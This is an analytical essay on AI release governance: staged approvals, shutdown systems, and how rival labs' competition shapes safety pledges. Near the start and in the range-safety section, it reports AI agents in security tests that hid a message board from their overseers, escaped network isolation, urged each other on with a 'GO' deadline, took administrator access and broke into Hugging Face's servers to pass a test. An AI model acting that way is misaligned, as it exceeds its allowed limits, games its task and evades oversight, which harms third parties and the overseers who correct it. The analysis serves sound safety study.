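The best evidence for this view is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company did not intend to release. Nobody would have held a poll on releasing it, so a safety authority's veto over releases would not have applied.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and it meant to isolate each AI agent from the internet and from agents working on other tasks. In May, during training, agents had found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then a way to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the service out. Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the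 service, and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know that the agents had built a message board. By 8 July agents had restored both the board and the internet connection. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

Restarting the tests was effectively a go/no-go decision, and OpenAI made it without information that some of its own staff already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If someone outside the testing team had needed fresh evidence before agreeing to the restart, they might have heard from the people who saw the messages in May, and they might have questioned the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model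 had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

Focusing on release can make matters worse because it gives a company a reason to save its best safeguards for the models it sells. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards its customers get, to see what the models could do without them. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though that estimate may be generous because OpenAI had improved some of the monitoring with hindsight.

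Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The break-ins by Google's models happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. These tests invite a model to hack something, so they are weaker evidence of how models behave during ordinary work. But OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages during training, two months before the attack.

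Release is still an important boundary for misuse. A terrorist cannot get help from a model that only a developer's staff can reach, unless somebody steals the weights or helps from inside. Opening the model to millions of people removes that barrier immediately. Loss of control can happen before release, because it requires only a running model and a way out of its confinement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. A launch decision therefore guards against misuse much better than against loss of control.

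### From the training run to the update

A developer could hold a go/no-go decision at each stage of a model's life, and what it could undo afterwards would differ each time.

| Stage | What the decision would settle | What the developer could still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to start, and whether the computers can contain the model | It can stop and delete the weights, unless someone has stolen a copy |
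| Testing | Which safeguards to switch off, and whether the isolation will hold | It can end the test, but cannot undo a break-in |
| Internal deployment | Which staff may use the model, and for what | It can cut off access, but the model's work may survive in products and later models |
| Release to a few customers | Who they are, and what the model may do for them | It can withdraw the model and contact everyone affected |
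| General release of a hosted model | Whether the safeguards can withstand millions of users | It can withdraw the model, but not what people have made with it |
| Update | Whether the change needs new evidence | It can usually restore the previous version |
| Publication of the weights | Whether the model is safe without its safeguards | Almost nothing |

GPT-6 Astra passed through most of these stages in about a month. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, it approved work on the model piece by piece, which is close to making a launch decision for each experiment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that some training and tests met the new standards, while many other jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

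OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in two steps. It gave businesses access first, on 3 September, so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But Willison (2026), who writes a blog on AI software, quoted the company as planning to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days are enough to catch a fault that appears in one in a hundred conversations, but they give businesses little time to repair software and customers little time to notice a fault that develops over weeks of use.

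On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain the limits of its evidence on alignment, cautioning that an absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in every setting. The warning was sensible, but it came six days after the release began. A procedure that treated release as one stage among several would have required someone to decide whether the clarification changed the case for wider access.

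Internal deployment can also reveal what tests have missed. The model for long tasks that OpenAI paused in July had failed in ways the company's tests did not cover, and OpenAI later restored only limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict all of a model's behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the means to pause access or return to an earlier version. OpenAI published the paper on 20 July, the day its investigators connected the company's own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

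### What a developer can take back

A developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 when the US government ordered it to. Even the aviation-based approach that Amodei proposed in June would let the authorities have a release "blocked or reversed". Because it can be reversed, a hosted release is more like opening a bridge, which engineers can close if they find a crack, than like launching a rocket.

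A developer remains technically able to withdraw a model after release, but doing so causes more harm as people come to depend on it. In the first week, withdrawal disappoints some early customers. A year later, a hospital may use the model to arrange appointments, and programmers may have built products that work with no other model. A company that relies on being able to withdraw a model should therefore keep the previous version running for a while, so that customers can return to it.

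None of this applies to published weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, and people with enough skill can train away a model's refusals. The comparison with a rocket works well here, because the developer gives up control for good with one decision. Someone will probably remove the model's safeguards, so whoever decides to release it needs to know what it can do without them.

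A cautious developer could host a model for several months before publishing its weights, to learn which tasks people use it for and which faults they find. Hosting would reveal little about what people could do with an altered copy, so testers would have to alter one themselves. If they showed that the altered model could help with a mass attack, promising to monitor for misuse after publication would not be enough, because the developer would have no way to stop it.

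### Fourteen days before the next model

An internal model can also influence its successors. As a model does more of a developer's research, the next one may arrive sooner, and it becomes harder for people to check the first model before the second depends on its work. Amodei (2026) called this recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

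On 30 November, Anthropic announced a voluntary, experimental 14-day wait. It begins when the company finishes training a model more capable than its predecessors, according to Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026). During the wait, staff may not use the model for research into making future models more capable, but they may use it for safety tests and alignment research once Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days after a significant jump in capability, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A public authority could extend that wait.

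Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. How much the wait slows development depends heavily on its length. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 rounds a year in which each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Since training does take time, a 14-day wait would hardly slow a developer that produces a new frontier model every few months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported Amodei's view that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

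Two weeks may also be too short to find serious problems. In the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the first message between agents appeared on 12 May, and OpenAI stopped the tests 68 days later. The comparison is inexact because those agents were running during training and testing. But a team with 14 days from the first message would have run out of time on 26 May, the day an agent first reached the internet.

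The wait also differs from a go/no-go decision because it ends automatically. At NASA, a crewed flight stays on the ground until the responsible people agree to accept the risk. Under the rule as Anthropic announced it, a model may join capabilities research once 14 days have passed. Amodei's legal version is closer to NASA's process because an authority could extend the wait, but the developer could still proceed if the authority did nothing. A stricter rule would require a named safety official to sign a statement of what the company learned during the wait.

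The exception for safety work will be hard to enforce. A model that writes better monitoring software is also doing engineering that could speed up training, and the same researcher may work on both. But without the exception, Anthropic's safety staff would have to study a new model without using their best tool. A record of the jobs the model did during the wait would let an outside evaluator check what the company had counted as safety work.

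### More than one gate

People who favour NASA's approach can answer that NASA approves a programme phase by phase for years before launch. On this view, an AI developer should require approval at every stage where the danger or the number of people exposed increases, rather than only at release.

Each decision would need its own evidence. Before training, there is no model to test, so the safety authority would examine the security of the computers, the monitoring and the forecast of the model's capabilities. Before internal deployment, it would examine how the finished model behaved in tests and what it could access inside the company. Before a wider release, it would review the first customers' experience, as Barkett and colleagues also propose. Sexton argues that clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", so oversight should continue afterwards.

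Amodei's proposals for legislation cover training and internal use as well as release. The embedded evaluators he called for in September would help assess both a company's training methods and its finished models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer now signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, so a named person is responsible at the first gate, though that person works for the company.

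The power to halt should be separate from the power to ship at each of these points. A research manager waiting for a result has as much reason to restart a test as a product manager has to release a model. After July, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the engineers before Challenger's launch could not put it on those who wanted to launch. A similar rule for restarts would require the consent of someone who does not need the results.

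Adding review stages does not automatically catch more faults. If five reviews each had an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). If all five relied on the same misleading test, the chance would stay at 50%. The stages therefore need different kinds of evidence, and the last reviewer should not treat earlier approvals as proof of safety.

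### Which updates need a new decision

A hosted model keeps changing after release. Its developer may train it further, rewrite its standing instructions, or let it use new tools or work longer without supervision. Reviewing every change as thoroughly as the first release would be impractical, but exempting all changes would let a company get approval for a cautious model and gradually turn it into a different one.

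The weights are a poor guide to which changes matter. OpenAI's 100-fold difference in the tendency to attack infrastructure came from a model's instructions and the software around it. A developer could therefore change a model's behaviour enormously without altering a single weight. A company could require a new go/no-go decision when an update does any of the following:

- makes the model substantially better at a dangerous task
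- gives it new access, such as the internet, customers' accounts or other agents
- weakens or removes a safeguard
- opens it to a much larger or less supervised group of users.

The FAA similarly requires a launch company to get approval for a change that matters to public safety, even if the rocket looks the same. Smaller changes to an AI model could go ahead after automatic tests, with the safety authority checking a sample. An urgent repair that only tightens a safeguard should go out at once, because waiting for approval would leave customers exposed. The authority could review it the following week.

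Small changes can add up. Suppose a full review is required only when an update raises the rate of unauthorised actions by 20% or more, and ten successive updates each raise it by 10%. None triggers a review, but the final rate is 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review, not with the version it replaces.

In an invented but plausible example, a developer that makes 50 changes a year could not give each a two-week review, because the reviews would take 100 weeks. If four changes needed 15 working days of review each, ten needed two days each and the rest needed none, the total would be 80 working days, which a small permanent team could manage. The reviews would also need processors for testing and some time from the staff who knew the model best, to answer questions.

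Needless delays would accumulate too. If each of five gates wrongly held back 5% of safe models, about 23% of safe models would be delayed at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). OpenAI said that its stricter controls after July came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The controls also held up some safety research, so the company moved that work to secure systems first. Scripps News reported that Amodei also described Anthropic's postponements as "costly delays". These delays are a reason to reserve the slowest reviews for stages where a mistake would be hard to reverse. A trial with 20 customers might need a day's review, while publishing the weights could justify months.

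### The officer who can destroy a rocket

Rocket launches have a form of control after lift-off called range safety. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, a military officer outside the launch team traditionally did this job. The officer tracked the rocket's path and a continuous estimate of where the wreckage would land if the engines stopped. If that point crossed a line drawn to protect populated areas, the officer could send a radio signal to set off explosives on the rocket, and the launch director could not overrule that decision.

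When Challenger broke apart in 1986, its two boosters kept flying. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. It was too late to help the crew, but the officer's job was to protect the people below.

Many rockets now carry computers that can destroy them in flight without a human command. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The computers compare the rocket's position with limits that safety staff approved before the flight, and fire the destruct charges if the rocket crosses those limits. They react faster than a person and work beyond the reach of ground antennas. The launch range also needs fewer staff and less equipment for each launch. People still decide how much danger is acceptable, but they do it beforehand, when they set the limits.

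OpenAI wants a similar, fully autonomous shutdown procedure for the most severe problems. Thirty minutes is a long time for software to act unchecked. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

However, a model's misconduct is harder to define than a rocket's position. A monitor has to judge from an agent's actions and written reasoning whether it is exceeding its task. If the monitor misjudged 0.1% of 100,000 harmless runs a day, it would cause 100 needless shutdowns daily. A needless shutdown during a test might waste some computing time, but suddenly stopping a model that a hospital was using could hurt someone. Automatic shutdown therefore suits tests and training best, and a hosted service may need gentler steps first, such as removing the model's access to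 a particular tool.

The rocket's destruct system has its own batteries and does not depend on the guidance computer, which may have failed. An AI developer's shutdown system would need the same separation. In July, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so they might have been able to disable a shutdown system that ran there. Even if a shutdown had stopped the agents, stolen credentials would still have been usable and intrusions would have remained on other companies' computers.

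Automatic systems can fail as well. On Starship's first test flight in April 2023, the charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, and SpaceX had to improve the system before the next flight. Unlike rocket engineers, who cannot rehearse destroying a real rocket before every launch, a developer can rehearse a shutdown with a harmless model as often as it likes and check whether any copies are still running.

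## Whether a company can hold back while rivals go ahead

NASA's technical authorities work inside one government agency, so when they keep a rocket on the ground, the mission waits. An AI developer that holds back a model can lose customers, staff and its technical lead to a company that releases a similar one. The public may then be no safer than if the developer had released its own.

### Two companies with the same kind of model

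Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Another month of work would make either model safe to release. Without that work, criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals and banks. The figures below are invented.

- A company that releases a month before its rival gains $30 million, and the rival loses $30 million. If they release together, neither gains.
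- If either company releases now, there is a 10% chance of a serious accident. A second early release does not raise that chance, because criminals need only one such model.
- An accident would cost each company $100 million, since customers and lawmakers would turn against the whole industry. It would cost everyone else $800 million.

An early release by either company therefore costs each of them $10 million on average, and everyone else $80 million. The table shows the two companies' average results in millions of dollars.

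| | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −40, Birch +20 |
| **Alder releases now** | Alder +20, Birch −40 | Alder −10, Birch −10 |

Alder does better by releasing now, whatever Birch does. It gains 20 instead of nothing if Birch waits, and loses 10 instead of 40 if Birch releases. Birch faces the same choice, so the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both release and lose money, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited.

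If a safety authority at Alder delayed the release by a month, Birch would release first, Alder would lose $40 million, and the public would face the same 10% chance of an accident. If authorities at both companies, or a regulator, delayed both models, nobody would face that danger.

Even if only Alder has a launch authority, that authority can change the outcome when the danger comes from a fault in Alder's own model. Suppose Alder's model and a rival's each have an independent 10% chance of destroying their customers' files. If both companies release early, the chance of at least one accident is 19% (1 − 0.9²). If Alder holds back, it falls to 10%. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its instructions was such a fault, so OpenAI's refusal to release it protected people regardless of what other companies did.

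Whether a company waits also depends on how much it gains by being first. If a month's lead is worth only $5 million, a company that releases while its rival waits gains less than the $10 million it loses on average from the risk of an accident. Each company then prefers to wait, provided it believes the other will. If Alder's authority announces a hold, Birch therefore has a reason to wait too. A secret hold would not help, because Birch might release for fear that Alder was about to.

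Finally, a company that is far ahead loses little by holding back. If Birch needs another two months to finish its model, Alder can spend one of them on safety and still release first.

### Schedule pressure at NASA

NASA's managers also feel pressure not to delay. Before the loss of Columbia, the agency had promised to launch a key part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the deadline might have influenced how managers treated a foam strike on an earlier flight. More recently, the agency has been trying to return astronauts to the Moon before China lands its own.

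A NASA programme that misses a launch date can lose its budget or political support. But refusing to launch removes the danger of that launch, because no one else flies the same crew on the same faulty rocket. In 2024, competition between suppliers made caution easier, because NASA was the customer for both Starliner and Crew Dragon and could choose between them. A developer that holds back a model has no such customer to decide which company should go ahead.

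### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment. Semafor reported that the old policy had a simple trigger that would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless the company could be certain of safety, while the new one allows more flexible responses.

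Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

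Alder could say the same about Birch. The argument is sound for dangers that arrive with whichever model comes first, such as help with a cyberattack. It is weaker for loss of control, because a model that breaks out of Anthropic's computers does so whether or not rivals have been careful. A company could have kept its pledge on loss of control unconditional and made its pledge on misuse depend on what rivals did.

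Anthropic explained the change as at least partly a response to competitors, which Barkett and colleagues would count as a sign of drift more than of learning. The change was also consistent with what Amodei, the company's chief executive, had been saying. In a January 2026 passage that the blogger Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the commercial race would make it harder to focus on the risk of models acting on their own, and that he saw legislation as the only solution.

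Some people at Anthropic think outsiders misread the old promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. One commenter on the post cited an earlier description of such commitments, in which a company would delay a model "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as allowing an unstated exception whenever rivals did not delay.

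According to the post, Anthropic's promise was never firm, so competition did not make the company break a firm promise. A safety official would still have less to rely on, because anyone at Anthropic who wanted to halt training could have cited the pledge in January but not in March.

### When a rival's release loosens the rules

Some of Anthropic's commitments still depend on its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as version 3.0 did. News reports in February said that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Having such a lead resembles the case in which Alder is two months ahead, when caution has the least downside. A safety official who wants a pause may therefore first have to argue about how far behind the rivals are, which research and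 sales managers probably know more about.

OpenAI has a more explicit clause. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm that the risk had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
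- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A company that loosens a safeguard because it achieves little once criminals can get the same help elsewhere can underestimate the risk it adds. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model whose filter blocks 90%. If the filters fail independently, someone who tries both models once has a 10.9% chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.99 × 0.9). If OpenAI then lowers its filter to 91%, still better than the rival's, the chance rises to 18.1%.

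The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions, because it lets outsiders challenge the judgement behind the adjustment. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival is less demanding than it sounds, because OpenAI's minimum then depends on the least careful company in the market, however dangerous the models are.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

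### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4o

Companies had cut safety checks short before they wrote these clauses. In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022, inside its search engine Bing, without the board's approval. The account came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Microsoft initially disputed it. Within months of the test, Microsoft was promoting the new Bing as a challenge to Google's dominance of search.

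The GPT-4o case involved haste more than a missing approval. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. According to The Washington Post, staff had about a week to test it for catastrophic risks, and the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

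Both episodes are evidence that a safety check can become less effective without an executive overruling anyone. In India, according to Kokotajlo, the people who could have refused the release did not know about it. With GPT-4o, testers could object but had little time to find reasons to. A rule that holds each release until the safety authority signs would have addressed both problems. Neither episode shows that the models were dangerous, and the link to competition is partly inferred from the timing.

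### Delays that companies chose

Developers have also accepted delays while rivals kept working. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes the pressure to go ahead, as other companies were hurrying to present their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, but it delayed the release by only a few days.

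A later delay did more competitive damage. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. According to Axios, it announced a two-week pause on 18 August in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use in which they operated other tools.

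In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply. Alder is in the same position when it does not know whether Birch is waiting.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can hold back despite competition, but weaker evidence that it would do so before anything had gone wrong. By August, OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, and another incident would have hurt the company far more than the first. In the two-company example, if an accident cost each company $400 million instead of $100 million, the average cost of an early release would be $40 million. Alder would then wait if it expected Birch to wait, even without a safety authority.

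### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he said no particular security incident or concern had caused the decision. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

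Anthropic is using the time for security and alignment, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will recover part of the lost time. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had postponed some model launches because its systems for detecting misuse were not yet good enough.

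Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. The criticism is fair, though Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could check the dates for outsiders if they were willing to publish their findings.

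Anthropic had made its stock market debut on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. On the day of Amodei's announcement its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, but there are several reasons not to:

- MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.
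- The delay was old news to anyone who had read the prospectus. Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.
- The stock had traded for less than two weeks, so there was little history by which to judge an unusual day.

Even if the announcement did raise the price, investors may have liked the proposed legislation or been relieved that the delay was so short. A fall would have been just as hard to interpret. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic loses customers or researchers to its rivals by the spring, and whether it extends the delay if the safety work is unfinished in January.

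### A race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei gave an argument for acting first that does not depend on the share price. He wrote that he had asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. After a few did, he wrote, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

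In the two-company example, Alder loses $40 million if it waits while Birch goes ahead, and $10 million if both go ahead. Alder would therefore prefer to wait only if a good reputation were worth more than $30 million. Reputation could plausibly be worth that much in recruiting to a company that competes for a few hundred leading researchers. The recruiting benefit seems more likely to spread cheap practices than to persuade companies to delay an important model for long.

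thezvi replied that Anthropic runs two races at once. By competing to build the most capable models, it also pushes other companies to build them faster. Amodei acknowledges the tension, since a company has more influence on safety when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for protecting a lead at the expense of a safeguard.

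### Pachocki's shared limits

The most direct way out of the prisoner's dilemma is for both companies to accept the same limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads a passage and gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. Testers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities over a long text:

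log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(correct token)

where *N* is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. A lower figure means better prediction.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the log-perplexities OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw great advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.7 the number would be about two. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

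Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a specific milestone. One candidate for that milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He sees this as urgent because he thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that Sam Altman supported the proposal. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

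The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki listed himself. According to Mint's *Explained*, he warned that developers test on different texts, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model by training it to reason better. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reported. Independent testers could partly solve that problem by scoring every model on the same secret text and averaging over characters rather than tokens, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

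In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several. He quoted a METR employee who was unsure it was the right basis for limits but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone. Developers are learning to get more from the same number of processors, and a cap on processors would miss that progress.

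A good measure would still leave each company with a reason to cheat. If Alder keeps to the limit, Birch gains $20 million by breaking it. A penalty of more than $20 million would remove that gain if inspectors caught every violation, but it would have to exceed $40 million if they caught only half. The White House accord is voluntary and has no such penalty. In September, Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. An agreement between rivals to hold back products is generally suspect under competition law, even when their motive is safety. The legislation he has since proposed would avoid this difficulty, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal.

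### Whether caution hands over the lead

Critics of restraint say that a careful company that slows down gives the lead to a careless one. President Trump makes the same argument about countries, warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down.

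A company that delays a release loses less ground if its rivals' progress depends on its models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train models on the answers of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on training would reduce the American lead but, in ChinaTalk's view, would probably not eliminate it.

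These estimates are uncertain, and a company can steal an unreleased model or method. They are also of little use for judging competition between American developers. OpenAI can finish its next model without Anthropic's, so if Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI can gain most of that time. The objection is strongest when companies are about equally capable, which is also when shared limits would help most.

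A company that makes this objection also assumes that it is the careful one. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each sincerely believe this about their own company and conclude that the world is safer if it stays in front. A safety authority could ask for evidence. A manager who wants to release a model early because a rival is less careful should be able to name the safeguards the rival lacks and show that the early release would keep people from using the rival's model. Without that evidence, the manager has given only a commercial reason to proceed.
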